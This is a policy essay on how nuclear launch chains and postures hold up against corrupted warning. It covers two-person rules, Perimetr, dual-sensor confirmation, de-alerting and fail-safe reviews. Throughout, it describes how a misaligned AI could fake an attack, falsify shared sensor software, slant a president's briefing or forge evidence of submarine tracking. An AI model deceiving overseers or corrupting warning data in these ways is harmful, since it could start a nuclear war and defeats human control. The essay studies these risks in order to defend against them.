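| Integrity of command | Strong: crews reject a message without a valid code | None: the order is genuine | Strong if the crew needs a code from outside, weak if it does not |
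| Containment | Helps if different forces use different codes and links | Little: the leader can order the whole force to launch | Strong: one crew controls a small part of the force |
| Soundness of command | Some: an officer may query an order that makes no sense | The only one of the three that applies | Some: several officers must agree, though they may share the same false picture |

Even a catastrophe contained to one crew would be enormous, because a single missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The integrity of the launch chain also varies between countries. An American submarine crew reportedly needs a code from shore to open the safe that holds a launch key, while a British crew can launch without any code from outside. Britain accepts this so that its submarines can retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government. Before opening the prime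 minister's sealed letter of instructions, the crew would have to conclude that such an attack had happened, and one of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. To deceive the crew, an AI would have to silence every source they might check, and do so for long enough to convince them.

Torges also explains why the three safeguards develop unequally. Integrity and containment protect a commander's control, so commanders want them. Soundness constrains the commander, who usually has to agree to it, so commanders often resist it. Leaders therefore have the least reason to build soundness, the only one of the three that could help them if they were deceived. They might think differently if its advocates presented it as protection against deception. A president who would never accept a veto by the secretary of defense might still want someone assigned to check whether the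 briefing was true.

### What a valid code proves

A matching code is very good evidence that a launch order came from a genuine command centre, but it is no evidence about the reasons for the order. A president fooled by a fake attack would send the order through the same command centre, with the same codes, as a president responding to a real one. Because a match is equally likely in both cases, it should not change how likely the crew think it is that the attack is real.

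Stronger cryptography or a longer code would make it harder to impersonate the leader but would not affect what the leader believes. The official requirements for US nuclear command also do not mention accuracy. Shanahan lists them from doctrine: the system must be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring, though "secure" could be read to include protection against false data.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a US missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. He could also have asked how he could know that the president's information was accurate. The Air Force's position was harsh, but there were reasons for it. If every crew had to be convinced that a launch was justified, an enemy could hope that many would remain unconvinced, and each crew would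 need a briefing that somebody could falsify.

Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but an order to retaliate against an apparent attack would look lawful to a crew whether or not the attack was real.

### Two-person rules

American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to launch one alone. Each underground control centre for land-based missiles has two officers, who must turn their keys at the same moment, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. Five such crews oversee a squadron of 50 missiles. According to published accounts, a prompt launch requires "votes" from two crews.

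The two-vote rule makes it hard for one rogue or deceived crew to start a launch, but it also gives crews little power to stop one, because at least four of the five would have to refuse. If each crew independently had a 20% chance of refusing a genuine order, the chance of at least four refusing would be 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 0.7%. Even if each crew were as likely to refuse as to obey, the launch would go ahead about four times out of five. These percentages are invented for illustration. Requiring only two votes favours obedience, which is a reasonable choice if the main fear is that an enemy attack will destroy some of the control centres.

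A second person can make a difference by interpreting a situation differently from the first. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. According to one officer aboard, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and a senior colleague, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Other crew members' accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing. If the story is right, Arkhipov had no better information than the captain but interpreted the same explosions differently. Petrov did roughly the same with his satellite warning in 1983.

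No two-person rule applies to the US president, so the person whose beliefs matter most is also the only one in the American launch chain who can act alone.

### A second official's consent

Several proposals would end sole authority. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman suggested requiring the secretary of defense to certify that an order for first use was authentic and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Analysts at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, instead proposed requiring the consent of the vice president and the speaker of the House. A bill that Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced repeatedly since 2016 would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised the strike.

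The sponsors of proposals to require a second official's approval for a launch worried mainly about a reckless or unstable president, and they designed the proposals accordingly. An attorney general, for example, could certify that an order was legal without checking whether the facts behind it were true. To protect a deceived leader, the second official would need the right to ask about the evidence and some means of checking it.

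Defenders of sole authority reply that consultation takes time, that officials may be dead or out of reach, and that an enemy might gamble that those consulted would disagree. Allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first might trust that threat less if a second person could block a launch. Some lawyers doubt that Congress can legally divide the president's powers as commander-in-chief.

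The usual answer to the problem of time is to require a second consent only for first use and exempt retaliation. This works well against recklessness but fails against false warning. A president who believed a fake attack was under way would regard the order as retaliation, and so would everyone else on the call. To prevent this, the exemption would have to apply only after a nuclear weapon had exploded, but then a president could no longer launch on warning alone. Longer decision times and other changes of posture would ease this conflict. A second consent would help more in a crisis that built up over days, when there would be time to ask who had written the intelligence assessment and what they had left out.

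How much a second official adds depends on where that official's information comes from. Suppose that a deception has a probability *p* of convincing either official, and that *c* measures how closely their judgments move together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. The chance that it convinces both is

*p*² + *cp*(1 − *p*).

If each official has a 30% chance of believing a false claim and their judgments are independent, requiring a second consent cuts the chance that the claim succeeds from 30% to 9%. If both read the same AI-written briefing and the correlation between their judgments is 0.8, the chance that both believe it is about 26%, which is hardly an improvement. To judge more independently, the second official would need separate staff, separate access to the raw reports and preferably different software.

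Requiring two people to agree also has a drawback that defenders of sole authority could emphasize more than they usually do. An AI that wanted to prevent a justified retaliation would have to deceive only one of them. Even without deception, if each official had an independent 5% chance of refusing a warranted order, the chance that at least one refused would be nearly 10%. A state seems unlikely to attack because it had a one in ten chance of escaping retaliation, so the damage to deterrence looks modest on these numbers. It would be larger if the second official were often hard to reach.

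Other countries already partly divide launch authority, at least on paper. India and Pakistan have councils for nuclear decisions. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are each reported to have a nuclear briefcase, but outsiders disagree about whether the president needs either of the others to order a launch.

### Perimetr

Perimetr, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership, is a hard case for the idea of human control. According to people who had worked on Soviet command systems, it worked roughly as follows. The leadership switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and tested whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no answer, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire special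 rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, whose own crews might be dead.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) likewise describes a system that automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official. On these accounts, humans switch the system on, and officers later give the launch order by firing the rockets. Those officers could perhaps refuse. But the machine determines whether the conditions for handing them authority exist, and the missiles respond to a radio signal without anyone beside them turning a key. The launch chain is therefore not human-only, although a government could truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop.

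The officers in the bunker would be very poorly placed to judge what had happened, because they would know only that the system had detected explosions and that nobody was answering. A deceiver would have to wait until the leadership had switched Perimetr on, then falsify the readings and cut the links to Moscow at the same time. Faking the shock, light and radiation of many explosions at separate sites would be extremely difficult from outside the system, but far easier for software that already processed the sensors' data. Cutting the links, which Acton compares to pressing a pause button, is less dangerous when a state waits for them to return, but with Perimetr switched on it would meet one of the conditions for launch.

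In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimetr was still on duty, but there is no reliable public account of how Russia has changed it since the Soviet period. Outsiders do not know whether it runs all the time or only in a crisis, what the duty officers' instructions allow them to refuse, or whether any modern AI helps interpret the sensor data.

### Why a state might automate anyway

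A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a defensive reason to build a system like Perimetr. Schwartz and Horowitz cite two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz's article is about a more aggressive use, in which a state automates its threats to make other states give way.

To test the idea, they surveyed members of the British Parliament and the British public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, that defended Estonia. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it, so that a computer would order the attack.

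A simple calculation shows why the result makes sense. Suppose a country would lose *Y* by giving way and *K* in a nuclear attack, and thinks the probability that the threat will be carried out is *q*. It should give way when *qK* is greater than *Y*. Automation raises *q*, which is usually tiny because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. But if *K* is a hundred times *Y*, a *q* of just over 1% is enough, so a leader with a reputation for recklessness might get the same result without building an automated system.

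The survey is good evidence that an automated threat would frighten people more, since it included politicians as well as the public. It is weaker evidence about what governments would do, because its respondents lost nothing by backing down in a hypothetical crisis, faced no pressure from allies and could not investigate the threat. A government facing a real threat would want to know whether the machine existed and whether anybody could switch it off. The threatening state would be bluffing if it had secretly kept an off switch, but without one its own survival would depend on its sensors.

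Such a system would also make influence much easier for a misaligned AI. A computer that had to attack if NATO troops entered Estonia would need some way of recognising them. An AI that could falsify the evidence of their arrival could trigger an attack without persuading a leader, outwitting a suspicious officer or stealing a code. No state is known to be building such a system, and most leaders probably would not want one because they value their freedom to change their minds. A state that was losing a war and had run out of other threats would be the most tempted to build one.

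### Human control as a test

Even a government that never automates its launches could lose the ability to judge the reasons for launching. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in September 2026 that keeping a human in the loop is important but not sufficient. It doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that they have to rely on it.

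The American command that would carry out a launch order shows signs of that dependence. Daryl Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, helping to analyse and interpret large streams of data. He did not say that they assess missile warnings, and much of the command's work is routine. But the use he described is compatible with every promise of human control the United States has made.

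NTI recommends fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

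To test for deception, reviewers would have to examine the leader's briefings as well as the launch procedure. They could take a claim from a briefing, such as that a rival is fuelling its missiles, and time how long an officer needs to trace it back to a satellite image without using the AI that wrote the summary. If this takes an hour and the leader would have ten minutes to decide, a human would still give the order but could not check the reason for it in time. Reviewers could repeat the exercise with a false claim planted in the briefing.

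States would probably keep the results of such reviews secret, so the reviews would do little to reassure rivals. Perry World House still sees some room for agreement. Much military AI has commercial origins, so the standards and testing practices for it are already partly public, and governments could refer to them in an agreement without describing classified programmes. For example, they could promise to use deliberately falsified inputs to test any AI that summarises warning data. Other states could not easily verify that promise, but each government would have good reason to keep it, because false data that fooled the AI would also mislead that government's own leader.

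## Nuclear postures that withstand corrupted warning

People in a launch chain can rarely check the warning they are acting on. A state can partly make up for this by adopting a nuclear posture that depends less on early warning, so that an AI gains less by corrupting that warning. A state's posture covers which weapons it keeps ready, how quickly it could launch them and what would have to happen before a launch.

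The table lists the measures by how much they rely on warning, from most to least. States can combine them.

| Measure | What a false warning could still cause | Earliest launch of land-based missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Dual phenomenology | A launch, if both kinds of sensor report the same false attack | Minutes after the warning |
| Keeping the option to launch on warning but planning not to use it | A launch, if the leader abandons the plan under pressure | Minutes after the warning |
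| Waiting for detonations | Higher alert and dispersed forces, but no retaliation | After the first warheads land |
| De-alerting | An order to restore alert | Half a day to several days |
| Storing warheads apart from missiles | An order to bring the two together | Days to months |

### Two kinds of sensor

Under dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, the launch decision still depends on warning, but the rule is meant to make that warning more reliable. The United States uses infrared satellites and radars. Russia also has both, but for most of 2015 it had only radars, because its old warning satellites had failed and the first replacement did not reach orbit until November.

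How much the second sensor adds depends on what the two have in common. Suppose that the satellites and the radars each report a nonexistent attack in one hour out of 10,000. If nothing connects them, both will do so in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, or about once in 11,000 years. Now suppose that both reports pass through the same software, and that a fault there falsifies both in one hour out of a million. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the error rates of the two sensors and *s* is the rate of the shared fault, then

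joint false-alarm rate ≈ *f*₁*f*₂ + *s*.

With these numbers, both sensors err together at a rate of 101 in 100 million, or about once in 113 years. That is about a hundred times the rate without the shared fault, even though the shared fault is a hundred times rarer than an error in either sensor.

Halving the rate of shared faults would roughly halve the joint rate, while making the radars ten times more reliable would lower it by less than 1%. A third kind of sensor would help no more than better radars if its data went through the same software. The most useful work is therefore engineering that makes the two sensors more independent, such as giving them separate links, programs and suppliers.

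A misaligned AI in the shared software could behave perfectly for years and then cause its one false alarm in a crisis, like the hidden deceiver in the earlier Bayesian example, so it would not have a fixed error rate.

Dual phenomenology also makes a state more likely to miss a real attack. If each sensor would detect 99% of real attacks, a state that required both to report an attack would detect about 98%, and so miss twice as many as a state that relied on one. To hide an attack, an AI would need to blind only one sensor, although officers would be unlikely to ignore a report from the other.

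Waiting for radar, as the rule requires, also uses up most of the half hour that an attack from another continent would allow. A satellite can detect a missile soon after liftoff, but a radar can't detect it until it rises above the radar's horizon. If a radar detects a missile 4,000 kilometres away travelling at about seven kilometres a second, less than ten minutes remain before impact.

### An option that planners keep but try not to need

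States want the option to launch on warning because some of their weapons might not survive an attack. Missile silos, for example, cannot move, and an enemy knows where they are. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state whose weapons are vulnerable can try to ensure retaliation by launching them before the attack lands.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) traces today's alert forces to Cold War fears that a first strike would destroy a country's nuclear weapons and its means of commanding them. From 1961 to 1968, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. It ended the flights after several accidents but kept its land-based missiles on alert.

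Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* describes how George W. Bush and Barack Obama both called for taking missiles off "hair-trigger" alert as candidates, but kept the existing arrangements once in office. Obama's 2013 guidance told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans, but to keep the ability to do it.

Brown and Lewis thought the president should go further. They proposed written guidance that replaced the requirement for a prompt response with plans for US forces to wait days or longer before any retaliation. The military would also have to deploy and exercise on the assumption that it would wait. Some missiles and submarines would stay on alert, so that the president would have time to confirm that an attack had happened and establish how large it was and who had launched it.

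Changing the plans costs almost nothing and needs no treaty. The exercises may matter more than the guidance, because a president who has rehearsed waiting is less likely to feel that waiting is a failure. But the president could still launch the missiles within minutes, so the protection against a false warning lasts only as long as the president's resolve to wait. An AI that slanted the briefing could make launching on warning look prudent, especially if officers who feared losing the silos were already recommending it. Rivals also can't see a change in secret plans, so it would do little to calm them.

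Deaile and Mauroni, who worked at a US Air Force research centre at the time, defend the present posture in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts* (2015). They reject the term "hair-trigger" and, like Chambers and colleagues, say that a president in doubt could wait. If they are right, a prompt launch is seldom necessary, and the best reason to keep the option is deterrence, since an attacker could never be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos.

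That is a real benefit, but it has to be weighed against the chance that a president uses the option by mistake. The Union of Concerned Scientists concluded that the United States should remove launch-on-warning options from its plans. Russia's published nuclear policy, by contrast, lists reliable data about a ballistic-missile launch against Russia as a condition under which it might use nuclear weapons.

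### Waiting for detonations

A state could instead resolve not to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded. This protects against false warnings better than any improvement in sensors, because a nuclear explosion is extremely hard to fake. Seismic stations in dozens of countries would register it, satellites would detect the flash, and leaders could telephone a city to check whether it had been destroyed. Even if every officer in the warning system believed a false alarm, leaders would know it was false within half an hour, because no explosions would have occurred.

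Britain and France can wait for confirmation of an attack before retaliating because each keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea. India's published doctrine provides for retaliation after a nuclear attack, and China traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear first strike before responding.

Waiting to retaliate would not expose cities to more of the incoming warheads, because a retaliatory launch cannot stop warheads already in flight. But a state that waits risks losing its own weapons. The United States has about 400 land-based missiles, which normally carry one warhead each, and outside estimates suggest that its submarines at sea carry more than 600 warheads. If an attack destroyed every silo, the United States would lose roughly two-fifths of the warheads it could otherwise launch promptly, and would still have several hundred. A faster response might also have destroyed some of the enemy's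 remaining missiles in their silos. For most purposes, these losses seem small compared with starting a nuclear war by mistake.

Waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating leaves other gaps. An explosion doesn't prove who used the weapon, so a third party with a single bomb could still turn two states against each other. To reduce that risk, a rule could require more caution after one explosion than after fifty. The policy also covers only retaliation. An AI adviser might still bring about a first strike by convincing a leader that a rival was about to attack. Proposals to require a second official's consent are meant to slow down that decision.

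### China's move in the other direction

China may be giving up its tradition of waiting. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest edition of the Pentagon's annual report, describes work on an "early warning counterstrike" that resembles launch on warning. The system would work in much the same order as the American one:

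- Infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.
- Large ground radars detect the missile later, thousands of kilometres away, and can probably confirm what the satellites saw.
- A commander could then order a counterstrike before the attack landed.

The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 silos in three desert fields with solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in a counterstrike of this kind.

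The evidence that China has the equipment to launch on warning is stronger than the evidence that it plans to do so. Satellites, silos and test launches are visible from outside, but the Pentagon infers their purpose and qualifies most of its statements about the counterstrike with "probably" or "likely". Missiles in silos may not carry warheads, and China has not announced a policy of launching on warning.

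*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources to explain why China would want a faster response. China's force was built mainly to deter the Soviet Union and had little ability to retaliate against the United States. After 2011, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary. They worried that American weapons could destroy most of their small arsenal and that missile defences could stop the rest. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and now has an estimated 620, along with some 320 new silos. Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on which defences and weapons the United States builds.

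China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated this in a November 2025 white paper. Launching a counterstrike on warning is consistent with that promise if the warning is true, but if it is false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating.

This development gives a misaligned AI a way to influence China's use of nuclear weapons that hardly existed while China planned to wait before retaliating. The warning system is also new, as the Soviet satellites were when Petrov distrusted them in 1983. In 2023, after a corruption scandal, China replaced senior commanders of its missile force with officers from the navy and air force, who may have had less experience of nuclear operations.

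Advance notice of missile tests would be an easy way to remove one source of confusion. China notified the United States and several other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It has a standing agreement with Russia to give notice of some launches, but the U.S. Department of Defense reports that China has shown no interest in a similar arrangement with Washington. Perry World House notes that China carried out another Pacific test in July 2026, so such notices are still needed.

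### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting means changing equipment or procedures so that a launch takes longer. Unlike a policy of waiting, which depends on a leader's restraint, it makes a quick launch impossible.

The best-known case for de-alerting is Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a chapter in a Hoover Institution volume. Blair wrote that Russia and the United States kept about a third of their strategic weapons ready to launch and had both geared their command systems to launch on warning. The danger was modest in peacetime, because good relations made officers more inclined to doubt an alarm, but he expected it to "spike upwards" in a nuclear confrontation. He also worried about deception, and thought the rule requiring two people to act together was arguably no longer an adequate safeguard in an age of information warfare.

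Blair's simplest proposal used equipment that was already in place. Each American silo has a safety switch that maintenance crews use to stop launch commands from reaching the missile. If crews left the switches in that position, nobody could launch a missile until someone had visited its silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert* gives estimates of half a day to several days for restoring all 450 missiles then in service. Submarines could patrol without installing electronic devices called inverters on their missile tubes. Blair thought that these two steps would add about 24 hours to the time needed to ready most of the force.

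Brown and Lewis list cruder methods that would take longer to reverse, such as covering silos with several metres of soil or removing the missiles' guidance units.

Unlike better warning, de-alerting also protects against a false launch order. Even if an AI obtained valid codes and sent a perfect message, crews would still have to drive to hundreds of silos and turn the switches by hand. The extra day would also give someone time to ask what the adviser had left out of a slanted briefing. It would help less against a provocation that developed over weeks.

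In 1991 both superpowers took forces off alert without negotiating a treaty. President George H. W. Bush took all American bombers off day-to-day alert, along with 450 older missiles. Within days, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded by standing down about 500 missiles and the Soviet bombers. The two governments could move quickly when they wanted to, but many of the missiles were already due for retirement under an arms-control treaty, so standing them down gave up little. Britain has used procedure to keep its forces at lower alert since 1998, when it announced that its submarine on patrol would normally need several days' notice to fire.

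The most ambitious plan came in 2015 from a commission of Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, led the commission. It wanted the United States and Russia to drop launch on warning from their strategies immediately, take 20% of their nuclear forces off high alert within a year and take the rest off within ten years. A later agreement would bind every nuclear-armed state. The plan listed a launch caused by a cyberattack among the dangers it would reduce, and more than 75 former officials, commanders and other specialists supported it. The United States and Russia did not adopt the plan.

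### Storing warheads apart from missiles

A missile crew that believes a false warning can't start a nuclear war if its missiles have no warheads. China stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles for decades. Outside analysts think that Pakistan still does this and that India did for a long time. India's missile submarines and its newer missiles, which are kept in sealed canisters, probably make separate storage harder.

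Blair designed an intermediate arrangement for the United States that would store warheads apart from their missiles but close to them. Half of 450 silos would hold missiles without warheads, and the neighbouring silos would hold only the warheads. On 11 submarines, some tubes would carry unarmed missiles and the tubes beside them would carry their warheads. Together with some bomber weapons in local storage, this would give the United States a reserve of about 500 warheads that it could make ready in days to weeks. An attacker would still have to find and destroy hundreds of separate sites.

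Blair was more cautious about the next step, which would move all warheads into a few depots on land. Restoring most of the arsenal would take weeks or months, so a false warning could hardly cause a launch. But the depots would be tempting targets. He wanted every warhead accounted for first, and he wanted all five long-established nuclear powers to take part, because even a small arsenal outside the arrangement could threaten the countries in it.

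Separate storage does more than any other measure short of disarmament to prevent a corrupted warning from leading to a launch. But it also creates a new kind of evidence for an AI to forge, because a picture of trucks leaving a depot is alarming when warheads normally stay there. The false online analyst in Panda's scenario, who claimed that a state had moved warheads to a forward base, would have a bigger effect if states normally didn't move them. Governments would at least have days to check such evidence.

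### Why governments have resisted

Critics of de-alerting worry that it would make an attack easier. Deaile and Mauroni calculate that an enemy would need more than 500 weapons to destroy the 450 silos and 45 launch control centres that the United States had in 2015. They argue that if the missiles were offline and the submarines' warheads ashore, a few weapons aimed at three bomber bases and two submarine bases could cripple the whole force.

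This is a strong argument against concentrating warheads in a few places, and Blair made much the same point about depots. It is a weaker argument against the safety switch. An enemy would still have to destroy each silo to be sure that its missile could never be used, so the count of 500 weapons depends mostly on the number of silos rather than on how quickly their missiles could launch. Submarines at sea would also still carry their warheads. Keeping missiles on alert does add the chance that they could be launched before the attack arrives, but this is useful only to a president who is prepared to launch on warning.

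Another worry is that two de-alerted states would race to restore alert in a crisis. The state that finished first might be tempted to attack before the other was ready, and the slower state, knowing this, might strike with whatever weapons it had ready. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy gave the risk of such a race as a reason to keep US forces as they were. A Pentagon advisory board had reached a similar conclusion in 1998 and called changing a stable force in this way "unwise in the extreme".

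*Hair Trigger Alert Policy Brief* answers that states would have no reason to race to put their silo missiles back on alert if both had already dropped launch on warning from their plans, because neither would need those missiles quickly. The brief recommends both dropping launch on warning and using the safety switch. Blair answered that existing postures already encourage a race, since both sides would rush to ready the rest of their forces in a serious crisis.

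Both replies depend on each state trusting that enough of its weapons would survive an attack without being put back on alert. The United States has good reason to trust this because it always has several submarines at sea. Russia relies more heavily on land-based missiles, and Blair himself described its forces as vulnerable to a surprise attack. He hoped that Russia would relax its alert posture if the United States did so first. It might, but Russian planners would have to believe that the American missiles had really been switched off.

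Verification is the hardest practical problem. Deaile and Mauroni think it is impossible because no nation would let inspectors into its launch centres or missile submarines. Blair thought outsiders could verify stored warheads quite well, the safety switches to a modest degree, and changes to war plans hardly at all. But the need for verification also grows as forces become less ready. If a state secretly kept 20 usable warheads, they would make little difference against 450 silos, but if its rival had put all its warheads in ten depots, the state could aim two at each depot.

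Inspection has become less likely since these plans appeared. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic forces and provided for inspections, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Regular disclosure would be a more modest step. A working paper that the United Nations (2015) published for that year's review of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty called for annual reports on the readiness of nuclear weapons. Such reports would be hard to check, but a sudden change in them would at least prompt questions.

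Some critics object more to where de-alerting might lead. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critical study from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, began with disarmament advocates' pressure to cut arsenals towards zero. Deaile and Mauroni likewise called the commission's plan a stepping stone to total disarmament. They were right about Global Zero's long-term aim, which it states openly, but that aim doesn't determine whether leaving a safety switch off would make a government's present arsenal safer.

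### What a waiting state depends on

A state that waits out an attack before retaliating does not depend on accurate warning, but it does need surviving weapons, a living person with authority to order their use, and a way to transmit that order. An intruder might disrupt the transmission. A state that launches on warning is vulnerable to false data instead, so an AI might be able to exploit whichever weakness a state has left open.

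Faking an attack on a state that launches on warning would be more useful to an AI with no missiles of its own than cutting the communications of a state that waits. The fake attack alone might cause a nuclear war. Cutting communications causes no explosions and gives the state no reason to retaliate, so it matters only if some nuclear-armed state really attacks at that moment. An AI could try to arrange such an attack, perhaps by telling a rival that the state could not respond, but it would then have to persuade a government to start a nuclear war.

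This advantage disappears if a state treats silence as evidence of an attack. Perimetr did so in part, and officers with advance authority to launch might do the same. A state that plans to wait therefore needs clear orders that silence alone is not evidence of an attack.

An interruption in communications need not prevent a state with submarines at sea from retaliating after a real attack, because the submarines can stay there for more than two months. If engineers had a 30% chance each day of restoring at least one route to the submarines, the chance that every route was still closed would be 0.7⁷, or about 8%, after a week and less than 1% after two weeks. These numbers are invented, and nuclear explosions would make repairs much harder than an intruder could. But submarines can still carry out an order that arrives a week late, whereas no one can take back an order sent because of a false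 warning. Missiles in silos, and mobile missiles that an enemy is hunting on land, may not survive for a week.

Leaders' beliefs about their communications may matter more than the equipment itself. A president who feared that an AI had compromised every link to the submarines might launch the silo missiles while that was still possible. The Simons Foundation's *An Alternative U.S. Nuclear Posture Review*, which sets out a Global Zero plan, combines no first use and de-alerting with investment in command networks that can survive an attack. It warns that neglecting these networks would leave an unacceptably high risk of launching on a false warning. Spare radio links and simple backup equipment give leaders more time to decide.

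The trade-off would be harder if AI could find the weapons themselves. Shanahan warns that AI able to reliably locate mobile missiles or submerged submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. That would make striking first more tempting, and could persuade a state that had given up launch on warning to return to it.

The threat to missile submarines depends heavily on whether finding one helps an enemy find the others. If an enemy had an independent 50% chance of tracking each of eight submarines, it would track all eight less than 1% of the time. With only two at sea, it would track both 25% of the time. A new detection method, however, would probably work against many submarines at once. The alternative posture review proposed just five missile submarines, which might keep two or three on patrol. Deaile and Mauroni object that relying on submarines alone concentrates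 all the risk in one type of force.

No state is publicly known to be able to track all of a major rival's submarines, and the physical limits that Goldstein and Salib describe still apply to an AI. Mobile missiles on land are probably easier to find, so detection is a more pressing problem for China, Russia and North Korea than for Britain, France or the United States. A misaligned AI could exploit the fear of detection without finding anything, by forging evidence that a rival had made a breakthrough in tracking. A navy would find this evidence hard to disprove without revealing where its submarines had been.

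### Fail-safe reviews

Most of these questions depend on details that outsiders can't see, such as whether two sensors share a program. An independent fail-safe review is meant to find such weaknesses from the inside.

The United States has held two fail-safe reviews of its nuclear weapons systems. In December 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up a committee under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to examine nuclear command and control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* says that the government later adopted improvements the committee identified. Congress ordered a new review in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022. *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, also by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing.

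The recent review covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, the NC3 system, and what the Pentagon calls "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems". The last item matters most here because it includes the sensors and software that leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. Much less is public about the reviewers' conclusions. The remit also did not clearly include the ordinary intelligence tools and office software that shape a president's briefings, where a misaligned AI might find it easiest to work.

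A state can review its own systems without trusting anyone else, so reviews avoid the problem that has held back de-alerting. In February 2026, five organisations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative and China's Grandview Institution, called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, perhaps through such reviews. Their statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), stresses that states can do this without negotiation, a treaty or verification. A former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former head of Pakistan's army signed it. The signatories hoped that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty would jointly endorse the idea around the treaty's review conference that spring, but the conference ended without an agreed document.

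A review that accounted for AI would begin with the shared fault in the two-sensor calculation. Reviewers would trace a satellite report and a radar report to the officer who assesses them, and list every program, supplier and cable that both depend on. They would have to repeat the review fairly often. The two American reviews were more than 30 years apart, but a supplier can replace an AI model in a few months, and a single update could put the same software behind two sensors that were independent at the last review.
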